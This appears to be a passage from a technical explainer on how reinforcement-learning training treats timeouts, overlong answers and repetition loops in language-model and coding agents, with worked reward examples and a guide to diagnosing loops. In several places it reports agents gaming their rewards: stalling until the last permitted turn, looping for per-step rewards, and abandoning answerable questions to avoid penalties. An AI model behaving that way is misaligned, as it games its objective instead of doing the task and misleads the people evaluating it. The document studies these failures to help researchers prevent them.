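When all attempts in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from them. This happens whether the attempts are all correct, all wrong or all timed out with the same score.

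Standard GRPO also penalises each token of a long failed attempt less than each token of a short one, because it averages over the tokens of each attempt before it combines the attempts. At an advantage of −0.25, each token of a 2,000-token attempt has a weight of −0.000125, and each token of a 20,000-token attempt has a tenth of that. *DAPO* reports that very long answers often contain gibberish or repeated words, which this averaging doesn't penalise effectively, so *DAPO* gives every token in the batch equal weight. *SWE-Master* (2026), a recipe for coding agents, divides by a fixed constant instead of the attempt's length for a similar reason.

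### Filtering and penalising overlong answers

*DAPO* trained a model with 32 billion parameters on maths problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 otherwise. At first, it penalised truncated answers. The researchers argued that this adds noise, because sound reasoning can be penalised just for being long, and they tried two remedies.

One is overlong filtering, which masks every truncated answer. The other is a graded penalty, added to the ordinary reward, that starts before the limit:

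| Length of answer | Added to the reward |
|---|---|
| Up to 16,384 tokens | 0 |
| 16,384 to 20,480 tokens | (16,384 − length)/4,096 |
| At the limit of 20,480 tokens | −1 |

A correct answer of 18,432 tokens earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. One that finishes at the limit earns 0, still better than the −1 for a short wrong answer. A truncated attempt without an answer earns −1 − 1 = −2.

In the group of eight, these rewards average −0.875. Wrong answers are 0.125 below the average and timeouts 1.125 below, so training discourages both, but timeouts far more. The penalty of 1 doesn't reinforce guessing here because a wrong answer scores 2 points less than a correct one. The penalty is half that gap, the same proportion as the penalty of 0.5 in the first table.

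The researchers added their techniques one at a time and measured accuracy on AIME 2024, a high-school maths contest. Filtering raised accuracy from 30% to 36%. Letting the probability of unlikely tokens rise faster brought it to 38%, and the graded penalty brought it to 41%. Weighting every token equally raised it to 42%, and replacing groups whose attempts were all correct or all wrong raised it to 50%.

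These gains depend on the order in which the researchers added the techniques. According to nano-verl's *Recipe*, the documentation of a program that implements the method, most of the paper's experiments, including the best one, ran without filtering because it overlapped with the graded penalty. The evidence is stronger for using each remedy separately than for using both together.

### What masking does to length

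In *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested masking directly on models that write code. They compared masking none, some or all of the truncated attempts. Masking more attempts made answers grow faster and settle at a length closer to the limit. But masking 30% of the eligible attempts made answers grow about as fast as masking all of them.

In Li and colleagues' formula, masked attempts still count in the group average. This creates indirect pressure to finish, but it was evidently too weak to keep the answers short. Longer answers aren't necessarily worse, but with more masking, accuracy rose faster at first and reached a lower peak. With complete masking, it then fell rapidly.

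Their compromise masks a random share of the truncated attempts that don't end in repetition, meaning those whose last 128 tokens differ from the 128 before them. An attempt that was still making progress may avoid the penalty, while one stuck in an exact 128-token loop keeps its low score.

Masking can also remove too much data. In the project that *What Broke & Why* describes, many good attempts were long and regularly hit the limit. Masking them discarded most of each batch and left too few attempts per group to compare. The reward stopped rising, and the reported loss did not indicate the cause. The team solved the problem by raising the limit.

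### Unfinished work that was already correct

A coding agent edits a software project to fix a reported fault, and automated tests can check the fix even if the agent never submits it. Developers disagree about whether a correct fix should earn any reward if the agent ran out of time.

Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) excludes from the training update any run that reaches its limit on context (the amount of text the model can take in), steps or time. Its developers argue that an agent may happen to find a correct fix in its first ten steps and then change other files at random. Rewarding that run would reinforce the random changes along with the fix. If the agent can earn a reward only by submitting, it has a reason to test its work until it is confident.

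In the paper's comparison on a model with 14 billion parameters, masking prevented or delayed a collapse in reward. In another run with masking, the agent wrote less per step and took more steps. The paper attributes this change to masking too, but shows no run without masking to compare it with.

*SWE-Master* started from the opposite problem, an agent that early in training sometimes kept writing and revising tests without submitting anything. About 20% of runs hit a limit and earned 0, the average reward fell, and training eventually collapsed. When the researchers tested the unsubmitted work, they found that about 24.3% of the truncated runs had already fixed the fault and would have earned the full reward if submitted. They attribute the delay to the agent's lack of confidence and to tests that were stricter than the task required.

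The modified program automatically submits the current state of the project when a run hits a limit, and gives half credit if that submission passes. Suppose the agent has probability p of passing if it submits now, and q if it continues to the limit. Submitting now earns p on average, and timing out earns q/2. Since q is at most 1, submitting now is better whenever p is above 0.5.

The agent can do better still by continuing until the last turn and then submitting, which earns q. The researchers made this easier by telling the agent at every turn how many steps remained. After reinforcement learning, its runs clustered at 120 to 140 turns out of a maximum of 150, while the earlier version tended to submit sooner. They interpret the extra turns as more thorough debugging, and the share of faults it fixed did rise from 57.8% to 61.4%. But an agent that knows how many turns remain and submits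 as late as it can would produce the same pattern, so the turn counts alone don't show which explanation is correct.

Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *FrogNano*, use the same half credit for a small coding agent with 4 billion parameters. They switched off both masking and *DAPO*'s type of length penalty. Every failed run earns 0, whether it timed out or not. A successful run that finishes in time earns 1 if it uses at most N tokens. If it uses n tokens, with n greater than N, it earns

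**1 − α·ln(n/N)**

where α sets the strength of the penalty. A solution ten times as long as the free allowance therefore loses 2.3α. This rewards short solutions without encouraging the agent to give up early on a hard task.

The effect of half credit depends on how the other attempts in the group score. If the average in a group of eight is 2.5/8 = 0.31, a timed-out attempt with half credit is 0.19 above it, so training reinforces that attempt, though less than a finished solution. If five of the other attempts are correct and two are wrong, the average is 0.69 and the same attempt is 0.19 below it. Half credit therefore encourages unfinished solutions when the group average is below 0.5 and discourages them when it is higher. Kim and colleagues chose most of their training tasks so that the model initially succeeded in about half of its attempts, which is close to the point where the effect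 reverses.

*Long-MDR* (2026), a recipe for research agents, also treats successful runs more leniently. It penalises idling, hitting the limit and looping only in unsuccessful runs, but penalises repeated searches even if the final answer is correct. The reward for a valid run can't fall below 0, so looping doesn't further reduce the reward for a failed run that has already scored 0.

Some timeouts have little to do with rewards. Before any training, Kim and colleagues' starting model hit the turn limit in about 96% of runs. The software connecting it to the project required a special action to finish, and the model often failed to take that action. Kim and colleagues wrote simpler software in which any reply without a tool call ends the run. The model then fixed 37.2% of faults, up from 8.3%, although they had also simplified the tools. A much larger model scored 66.5% with either version.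 With a small model, a designer should check that the agent can reliably end a run before changing the reward for timeouts.

Training further reduced the share of runs that hit the turn limit, from 31.6% to 9.8%, and raised the share of faults fixed from 43.8% to 56.4%. These figures are for a third version of the software, which the agent had not used in training.

### Whether longer runs help

How timeouts should be treated depends partly on what the model would have done with more time. In *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) tested seven small open models, without training them, and allowed up to 32,000 tokens per programming task. For several combinations of model and task set, more than half of the outputs used up all the tokens before the model had begun its answer.

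Of the outputs that timed out in this way, 94% contained a repetitive loop, whereas 99% of the outputs that gave an answer after more than 16,000 tokens of reasoning contained none. Most of the timeouts were therefore not slow solutions that needed a little more time. The result also supports treating repetitive timeouts differently from others, as Li and colleagues do.

The researchers then forced the models to answer by ending their reasoning after a set number of tokens. For most models, accuracy rose sharply over the first few thousand tokens and then began to level off. One model scored almost 20 percentage points higher with a moderate limit than it normally did, and another did best with no reasoning at all. Reasoning still helped stronger models, raising the accuracy of Qwen3-32B, the largest model tested, by 25 and 30 points on two sets of hard programming problems.

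Asking the models to be brief was less reliable. When Twist and colleagues told them to use no more than 8,000 tokens for reasoning, only one model improved much, exceeding the limit in 22% of outputs instead of 36%. Another exceeded it more often than before.

Raising an agent's turn limit can have a different effect from raising its context length. Together AI found that raising DeepSWE's context from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens improved its score by at most 2%. *SWE-Master* held the context at 128,000 tokens and raised the turn limit from 25 to 150. Its agent fixed many more faults, but improved little after 125 turns. The agents and training methods differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

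A blog post on training web agents, *Zero Intervention, Short Thinking, and More Actions*, gives a reason why turns might matter more. An agent looking for a website that meets several requirements may have to open each site to check them. No amount of thinking can replace that information. The post compares three training limits for an agent that learns from its own successful runs:

- With 30 steps from the start, the agent took many steps but performed poorly. The post attributes this to successful runs that contained many unhelpful steps, which the agent learned along with the useful ones.
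- With 10 steps, it performed much better but often stopped before it had finished. Most successes within 10 steps came from easy tasks, so it learned to end too readily.
- With a limit that rose from 10 to 20 to 30, it performed best. Once the limit reached 30, its runs became longer while its reasoning became shorter.

A short limit can therefore stop an agent from stalling but also make it decide too early. Raising the limit during training let the agent learn easy tasks first and then gave it time for harder ones. The agent learned only from successful episodes, so timed-out episodes had no direct effect on it, much as if the program had dropped those episodes from a group.

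More interaction doesn't help an agent that can't use what it finds. Hua and colleagues, whose agents took more steps as γ rose, also tested simply telling agents to try alternatives in unfamiliar situations. On Android phone tasks, this lowered the score in 8 of 12 comparisons. The largest fall was from 61.2 to 56.3.

### Loops in language-model agents

*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents repeat themselves. It counted a run as looping if the agent repeated an earlier tool call with the same inputs and got the same result. Such a call adds no information, just as switching adds none in the switch-or-commit example.

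On CodeGym, a set of tasks that require many tool calls, the small model Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs when it had its full history. The rate rose to 57.3% when the program summarised older steps to save space. Across six Qwen and Gemini models, an average of 59.5% of looping runs failed, compared with 33.4% of other runs. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 48% and 12%. Looping may cause some of these failures, but harder tasks could cause both looping and failure.

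A further test showed that forgetting causes some of the repetition. The researchers sampled the model's next action from 300 histories, with and without the record of its latest tool call. The model repeated that call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it. Forgetting can't explain all the loops, though, since the agent also looped with its full history.

Chen and colleagues reduced the looping rate from 57.3% to 15.0% by adding a penalty for each repeated call within GRPO. Their own method, DeLoop, reduced it to 6.1%. DeLoop finds a repeated call and the first later action that broke the loop, then trains the model to prefer that action to the repeated call. The average run fell from 15.0 steps to 4.7, while the success rate hardly changed (25.1% before and 25.9% after), so the extra steps had evidently added little. The success rate of a larger model, Qwen3-32B, rose from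 37.7% to 44.8%.

Blocking repeated calls didn't teach the agent to avoid them. Qwen3-8B still attempted a repeated call in 71.3% of tasks when a program refused such calls and returned the earlier result. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) also changes the training by penalising actions that lead to redundant information, and reports significantly less repetition, mainly in small models.

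A model can loop even if it has never received a reward for continuing. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied models trained to imitate a larger teacher model. When both models always chose the most likely next token, one student looped in 30% of its answers to contest maths problems, while its teacher looped in 4%.

Pipis and colleagues explain looping by arguing that repeating or restarting is easier to learn than making progress. Suppose the teacher takes the correct next step 70% of the time and goes back to the start 30% of the time. If the student can't distinguish the correct step from four others, it spreads the 70% over all five, giving each a probability of 14%. Going back keeps its 30% and becomes the most likely action, so a student that always picks the most likely action will go back every time. Choosing actions more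 randomly reduces looping, but they found that the students' answers were still longer than the teacher's.

Once a language model starts repeating itself in a loop, it can continue to the token limit. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) analyzes how likely the model is to escape at each repetition. If the chance is 1%, fewer than 1% of loops last 500 repetitions, but if it is 0.01%, about 95% do. Under default settings, one open model looped in 21% of structured outputs, such as lists of data fields, and 0% of ordinary prose outputs. Another looped in 16% and 7%, respectively.

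Rewards may still contribute. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs*, an online essay, argues that many training tasks give no reward for telling the user that a task can't be done. Admitting failure then earns 0, while carrying on has some chance of earning 1, so the model learns never to stop. The essay presents this as speculation and offers no direct evidence about the tasks companies use, but rewards set this way would create that incentive. If admitting failure earned 0.1, the model would do better to stop once its chance of success fell below 10%, but it might also abandon some hard tasks it could have solved.

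Outside training, developers rely on limits and reminders. According to *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026), LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building agents, warns that disabling its iteration limit may cause infinite loops. OpenAI's Agents SDK raises an error when an agent exceeds its turn limit. *RADAgent* (2026), a system that runs genetic analyses with an open model, detects when the model repeats a tool call after finishing its task and tells it to write a summary. This stopped 12 of 14 loops, and the other two ran until they hit the call limit.

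## Diagnosing a loop in a trained agent

Call limits and reminders can stop a loop, but they don't reveal its cause. The agent may have correctly learned that the objective rewards delay, or it may have failed to learn that a decision would earn more. The behaviour can look identical in both cases. Randløv and Alstrøm's simulated cyclist rode in circles because a bonus for progress also rewarded circling. *Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2015) describes policies for the same task that circled the goal forever because of faulty value estimates. A different way of updating the estimates soon produced policies that reached the goal.

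An experimenter can tell these causes apart by measuring the loop, then forcing the agent to decide, and then retraining it with one setting changed at a time.

### Measuring the loop

The share of truncated episodes doesn't distinguish an agent that is stuck from one that is slow. Suppose that 37% of episodes reach a limit of 100 steps. An agent that commits with a 1% chance at every step would produce this share, because 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.37. Its other episodes would end at every length up to 100, and under a limit of 200 steps only 13% would time out. If 37% of the episodes were true loops, the others would probably end early, and the share would still be 37% at 200 steps. (This check suits agents without a clock, since a longer limit gives a time-aware agent inputs that it never met in training.)

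Episodes in which the agent decides on the last step also have length T. The experimenter should count them separately, because they suggest that the agent can observe the current time step and benefits from waiting.

To confirm a loop, a program has to look for repeated states, ignoring any clock, because a clock would make every state different. Mudireddy and Patibandla (2026), in *PokeRL*, looked for repetition in agents learning the opening tasks of the video game Pokémon Red, where some agents paced between two tiles. They counted an episode as a loop if the agent visited one position more than 10 times, or if a detector for repeated action patterns fired more than 20 times. By this definition, 41.2% of 1,000 episodes looped. After they added penalties for revisiting tiles and repeating actions, the figure was 4.7%. The penalties discourage the same behavior that the definition counts,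 so the drop doesn't prove that the agents made more progress.

Their published rewards suggest that pacing increased the agent's return. Moving one tile earned 0.2. Reaching the tall grass, which ended one of the tasks, earned 20, or 35 with the bonuses for entering a new area. At their discount factor of 0.999, the one-step test gives a threshold of 0.001 × 35 = 0.035 per step, and the reward for moving was almost six times that.

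Pipis and colleagues counted a text answer as looping if it contained the same 30-gram (a sequence of 30 words or word fragments) at least 20 times. Such cut-offs are arbitrary, so it helps to check that the results hold with different ones.

The experimenter should also test the policy both by sampling actions from its probabilities and by always taking the most probable action, which is called greedy selection. Suppose a policy switches with probability 0.9 and commits with probability 0.1. With sampling, it commits after nine switches on average and almost never reaches a limit of 100 steps. With greedy selection, it never commits, so the loop appears only in the greedy test.

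Exploration can hide a loop in the same way during training. Suppose an agent with two actions picks one at random 10% of the time and otherwise switches. It commits by accident on 5% of steps, so fewer than 1% of its training episodes reach 100 steps. The training curves would show almost no timeouts, yet the policy without exploration would loop every time.

### Forcing a decision

The next test overrides the agent's action to make it commit at the start of the episode, in the middle or on the last step. The experimenter compares the return in each case with that of an agent left alone. The table gives the returns in three versions of the switch-or-commit example, with γ = 0.99, T = 100 and K = 0.

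| Rewards | Commit at once | Commit after 50 switches | Commit on the last step | Never commit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R = 1, c = 0 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0 |
| R = 1, c = 0.02 | 1 | 1.39 | 1.63 | 1.27 |
| R = −0.2, c = 0 | −0.20 | −0.12 | −0.07 | 0 |

With R = 1 and c = 0, any forced commitment beats the loop and the earliest is best, so an agent that loops has failed to learn. With c = 0.02, the loop beats committing at once, so the objective rewards delay. Committing on the last step still beats the loop, so forcing a single commitment late in the episode could wrongly suggest a learning failure. With R = −0.2, deciding at any step brings a loss.

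The rewards from looping and from committing have to be compared under the same objective the agent was trained on. If the program bootstraps at the cut-off, the experimenter should let the loop run well past the limit before adding up its rewards. Otherwise a rewarded loop may appear to earn less than committing, even though the agent is following its objective correctly.

The result of a forced commitment also depends on how well the agent chooses. R might be −0.2 only because the agent usually picks the wrong option. The experimenter should force each commitment twice, once to the option the agent prefers and once to the correct one. If the correct option earns more than the loop but the agent's preferred option does not, the agent stopped deciding before it learned to choose correctly.

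These averages can be noisy. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, and the agent is right 40% of the time, the expected average over 100 forced commitments is −0.2, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.19. Halving that margin takes about 400 commitments. Patterson and colleagues recommend separate random seeds for the agent and the environment, so that two versions of an agent can face the same conditions. This removes some of the noise from the difference between their averages.

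Pipis and colleagues did something similar with a language model that looped on a maths problem. They cut its answer off just before the final loop and had its teacher, a larger model, continue from there, always choosing the most likely token. The teacher made substantial progress and didn't loop. Progress was therefore still possible from that point, but the smaller model had not learned how to make it.

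### Changing one setting at a time

Forcing a decision shows whether looping or committing earns a higher return. Retraining with a different c, T, K or γ shows whether the agent responds to that difference. The most informative values to test are on either side of a threshold that the designer has calculated in advance. With R = 1, γ = 0.99 and bootstrapping at the cut-off, looping should earn a higher return only if c is above 0.01. If agents loop at c = 0.02 but commit at c = 0.005, the rewards are probably the cause. If they loop at both values, learning has probably gone wrong.

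| Change | If looping falls | If looping continues |
|---|---|---|
| Lower c to below (1 − γ)R | The agent was looping for the per-step reward, or a near-tie has gone | Deciding may bring a loss, or the agent has not learned to decide |
| Raise T | The agent may only have been slow, or each step carries a penalty that now adds up to more | The agent is stuck, or c is positive |
| Make K more negative | Timing out was a cheap way to avoid deciding | Discounting may hide the penalty, the program may not apply it, or the agent has not learned to decide |
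| Lower γ | The agent was looping for the per-step reward, or its values were inflated | Deciding may bring a loss, or the agent has not learned to decide |

No row is conclusive on its own. The result of lowering γ is especially ambiguous, because it reduces a loop's estimated value whether that value comes from real rewards or from an overestimate. Forcing the agent to decide immediately distinguishes the two cases, since this lowers the return if the loop is really rewarded and raises it if the loop's value is overestimated. If looping becomes more common at a lower γ, the agent probably assigns a negative value to deciding.

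A change to K requires checking whether discounting has made the penalty negligible and whether an agent that stops timing out has only moved its decision to the last step.

When the rewards cause the loop, the designer can correct them by the methods described earlier. Learning failures need other remedies, which depend on how the failure arose.

### Early avoidance

Suppose a correct decision earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, and timing out earns 0. *TIAR* (2026), a method for training language models to decline questions they can't answer, starts from these rewards and notes that answering has a positive expected reward only when accuracy is above 50%. An agent that is right 40% of the time averages 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so it gets more reward by letting the episode time out. But once it stops making decisions, it no longer finds out which choices were right, and its accuracy can't improve. An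 agent that had learned to choose correctly 90% of the time would average 0.8.

Bad luck can have the same effect on an agent that already chooses well. Suppose an agent is right 70% of the time, so committing is worth 0.4 on average, and it stops committing for good once its average reward so far falls below 0. The chance that its running total ever falls below 0 is 0.3/0.7, or 43%, so nearly half of all training runs would end in permanent avoidance, while the rest would show no problem.

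Psychologists call this the hot stove effect. Learners correct their estimates of options they overrate because they keep trying them, but they avoid options they underrate and so never discover the mistake. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, showed that the bias remains even if learners respond to a bad impression by trying an option less often rather than avoiding it. In one example, an option's payoffs average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Learners try it twice, then ten more times if the average is positive but only once more if it is negative. They end with an average estimate of −0.14, and 59% underrate the option. The bias fades as samples accumulate, so an agent that keeps making some commitments at random can recover.

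The closest measurements come from language models trained to say "I don't know". In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a model trained on school maths problems received 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and a penalty for a wrong answer. At the model's initial accuracy of about 70%, a penalty of 2.34 gave answering the same expected reward as declining. With a penalty 1.25 times as large, the model needed 75% accuracy for the two to be equal. Its accuracy passed 75% within 40 training steps, and it still answered 94% of the problems at the end of training.

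With a penalty four times the break-even level, the model needed 90% accuracy. Its accuracy in the two runs reached only 80% and 77% before it stopped answering, between steps 40 and 80. It then declined even problems that it had always solved before training. Whether it kept answering depended on how fast its accuracy rose.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how a model can stop answering questions that it is still good at. Three conditions have to hold in the models they analyse:

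- Answering everything loses reward on average.
- The decisions for different questions share parameters, so pressure against answering hard questions also reduces answers to easy ones.
- Declining is an action that the model samples during training.

If a model answers with probability p, the training signal for that choice is multiplied by p(1 − p). This factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.01, so the model learns very slowly once it rarely answers. Many training methods add a term that pulls the model back toward its original behaviour, but the same factor also weakens that pull. In tests, a model with 1.5 billion parameters stopped answering within ten updates, even on questions it could still solve.

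As the agent stops making decisions, its average reward rises from a negative number towards 0, so the training curve looks like progress. Plotting the reward alongside the share of episodes that end in a decision would reveal the problem.

In group-relative training, a larger penalty no longer makes the model more careful once answers become rare. Suppose only one attempt in a group of eight gives an answer and the other seven earn 0. Dividing by the standard deviation gives that answer an advantage of +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty. Che and colleagues point out that the training then behaves as if the penalty were 1, with a threshold of 50% accuracy.

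Their remedy is to make the model answer every question during training and report its confidence, with rewards for correct answers and accurate confidence. After training, the designer sets a confidence threshold below which the model declines to answer. For a switch-or-commit task, the equivalent would be to make the agent commit in every training episode until it chooses well. A smaller penalty for wrong decisions at the start of training may also work. If a wrong decision costs 0.5, an agent that is right 40% of the time averages 0.1, so committing still earns a positive reward on average.

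### Inflated values

An agent can also loop because it overestimates the return from looping. In the earlier example, the agent values both options at 5, although committing gives a reward of only 1. Full updates correct this error after 16 rounds at γ = 0.9 and after 161 at γ = 0.99, but never at γ = 1.

Correction takes longer in practice, because most agents update only the state they are in and move the estimate only part of the way to its target. With a learning rate of 0.1, each update closes a tenth of the gap. At γ = 0.99, an agent that keeps switching then needs about 3,000 switches before it values committing more than switching. If the episode stops every 50 steps and the program treats the value after the cut-off as 0, some targets are 0, and about 1,000 switches are enough. Bootstrapping at the cut-off removes these zero targets, so correction is slower again.

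The simplest check is to compare the agent's estimates with the returns it collects. An estimate of 5 in a loop that has earned 0 for thousands of steps is wrong. Another check is to train the agent twice, once from low initial estimates and once from high ones, and compare the results. In the example with γ = 1, estimates that start at 0 correctly reach 1, while estimates that start at 5 stay at 5.

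The designer can also prevent the error by merging the states of a loop into one state whose only actions are the ways out, so the states can no longer take their values from each other. *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Stochastic Games with Quantitative Objectives* (Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Weininger, 2023) describes this remedy. In the switch-or-commit example, merging A and B leaves committing as the only action, so the value is 1 immediately. A program can do this only if it knows which states form the loop, which is realistic for a small test task but seldom for a large one.

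### Near-ties and missing memory

Accurate values can still be too close together to guide the agent. With R = 1, c = 0 and γ = 0.99, committing is worth 1 and switching is worth 0.99, because the value of switching assumes that the agent commits on the next step. The difference is only 0.01, so a slightly larger error in the estimates can make the agent switch every time and earn nothing.

Bellemare and colleagues call this difference the action gap and proposed an update that widens it. If an action leaves the agent in the same state, the update computes the action's value as if the agent will take it again. When the program represents A and B as a single state, the value of switching equals 0.99 times itself, so it must be 0, and the gap grows from 0.01 to 1. If the program represents A and B as separate states, every switch changes the state and the update has no effect.

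The bicycle policies had this problem because the value estimates were coarse. The program stored them on a grid in which each cell covered 36 degrees of the direction to the goal, but a single step typically changed that direction by less than 0.2 degrees. The ordinary update produced policies that circled the goal. Widening the gap between action values helped produce policies that reached it after fewer rounds of computation.

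To test for an exact tie, the experimenter can reverse the order in which the program lists the actions. If the agent then commits at once, the tie-breaking rule caused the loop. A large difference in success rate between random and greedy choices also suggests a near-tie. In one of Pipis and colleagues' experiments, a small model had to find which of five branches led to a goal, and returned to the start after each wrong branch. It reached the goal in about 99% of tests when it chose steps randomly, but in only 44% when it always took the most likely step.

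In the training examples, each branch was chosen with equal probability, so the model should have rated them equally. It rated some slightly higher, and in 80% of consecutive visits to the junction the top-rated branch was the same as on the previous visit. Greedy selection always takes the top-rated branch, so the model kept trying branches that had already failed. When the researchers changed the examples to favour untried branches, the model stopped repeating itself and reached the goal every time.

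That remedy works only if the agent can tell what it has tried. Suppose there are two options, each worth a random number between 0 and 1, and the agent sees only the one it holds. A simple rule for an agent without memory is to commit to any option worth more than a fixed cut-off and otherwise switch. If both options are below the cut-off, the agent switches until the limit. With no discounting and no reward for switching or timing out, the best cut-off is 1/3. The agent then earns 0.59 on average but still loops in 1/9 of episodes. An agent that remembered both options could pick the better one and earn 0.67 on average.

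Forcing the agent to commit would beat looping in those episodes, so the loop would look like a learning failure, although the agent might be following the best rule of this kind. Retraining the agent with the missing information tests this. Mudireddy and Patibandla gave their agent a map of the tiles it had visited. The average number of different positions per episode rose from 34.2 to 48.1, and the number of steps per different position fell from 4.8 to 3.1.

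### Switching between training updates

An agent that decides promptly in every episode can still switch its choice during training, choosing A for a thousand episodes and then B for the next thousand. This differs from a delay loop, which occurs within an episode. To tell the two apart, the experimenter can save the policy at several points in training and run each saved version without further learning. If a saved version keeps switching between options until the step limit, the agent has a delay loop. If every version commits quickly but some choose A and others B, training is changing which option the policy chooses.

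Such changes may be temporary, but in some problems they never stop. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies tasks in which the reward depends on both the action and the agent's policy. One is Death in Damascus, a puzzle from philosophy. The agent goes to Damascus or Aleppo, and Death, who can predict the agent's policy, tries to meet it there. In the paper's version, the agent earns 10 if it avoids Death and 0 otherwise, and Death goes to each city with the same probability as the agent.

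If the agent goes to Damascus 99% of the time, that choice earns only 0.1 on average, while Aleppo earns 9.9. The agent learns to prefer Aleppo, which then becomes the worse choice. The best policy is to pick each city half the time.

Bell and colleagues proved that agents that learn action values can settle only on a *ratifiable* policy, meaning that every action the policy might choose is among the best available to an agent following that policy. The theorem assumes that the agent eventually takes the actions it values most and that its estimates become accurate if its policy settles. In Death in Damascus, only an even split between the two cities is ratifiable. An agent that takes its highest-valued action except when it occasionally explores at random never splits evenly, so its policy never settles.

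In a version of rock-paper-scissors where the opponent copies the agent's probabilities and a loss counts as −10, five such agents kept switching actions at longer and longer intervals. Each agent valued an action by its average reward over the whole history, so later switches probably needed more new evidence. Agents that mix their actions more smoothly did settle in some other tasks of this kind, if they reduced their randomness slowly enough.

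The basic switch-or-commit example has no such feedback, because R is fixed. Feedback can arise if an opponent adapts to the agent, or if the program keeps retraining the reward function on the agent's behaviour, as GAIL does. Changing c or K won't necessarily help in those cases, since the agent isn't delaying. It also helps to plot individual runs, because an average over runs that change at different times can look like a steady even split.

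### What to report

A reader can't interpret a truncation rate without knowing the step limit, the discount factor and how the program treats timeouts. The report should say whether the program adds a timeout reward, bootstraps at the cut-off and gives the agent the time remaining. The code is worth checking as well as the settings. When Patterson and colleagues tried to reproduce a well-known comparison of two algorithms, they found a possible bug that made one code library treat cut-offs as true endings even when set not to. This may be why the older algorithm's results differed between two versions of the environment code.

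The number of seeds matters because looping may affect only some training runs. Patterson and colleagues found that about 5% of runs of DQN, a standard algorithm, did very badly on a task called PuddleWorld. At that rate, an experimenter has a 60% chance of seeing no failures in ten runs, and needs 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Patterson and colleagues advise that five runs are almost never enough for a strong claim, and that even 30 can be too few.

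They also warn against discarding or replacing bad runs. Some researchers report the average of the middle half of their runs, which leaves out the lowest quarter. If 20% of the agents loop and score worst, this average excludes all of them. A plot of all the runs, or a range that covers most of them, would show the failures.

Papers should report results both with and without the timed-out episodes. Suppose an agent times out in 60 of 100 episodes at a limit of 100 steps. In the other 40, it decides after 12 steps on average and is right 36 times. Its accuracy is 90% among the episodes with a decision, but it decides correctly in only 36% of all episodes, and the average episode lasts about 65 steps. An agent that decides in every episode and is right 70 times would score 70% on both measures, so it would look worse than the first agent if the timed-out episodes were left out and far better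 if they were included.
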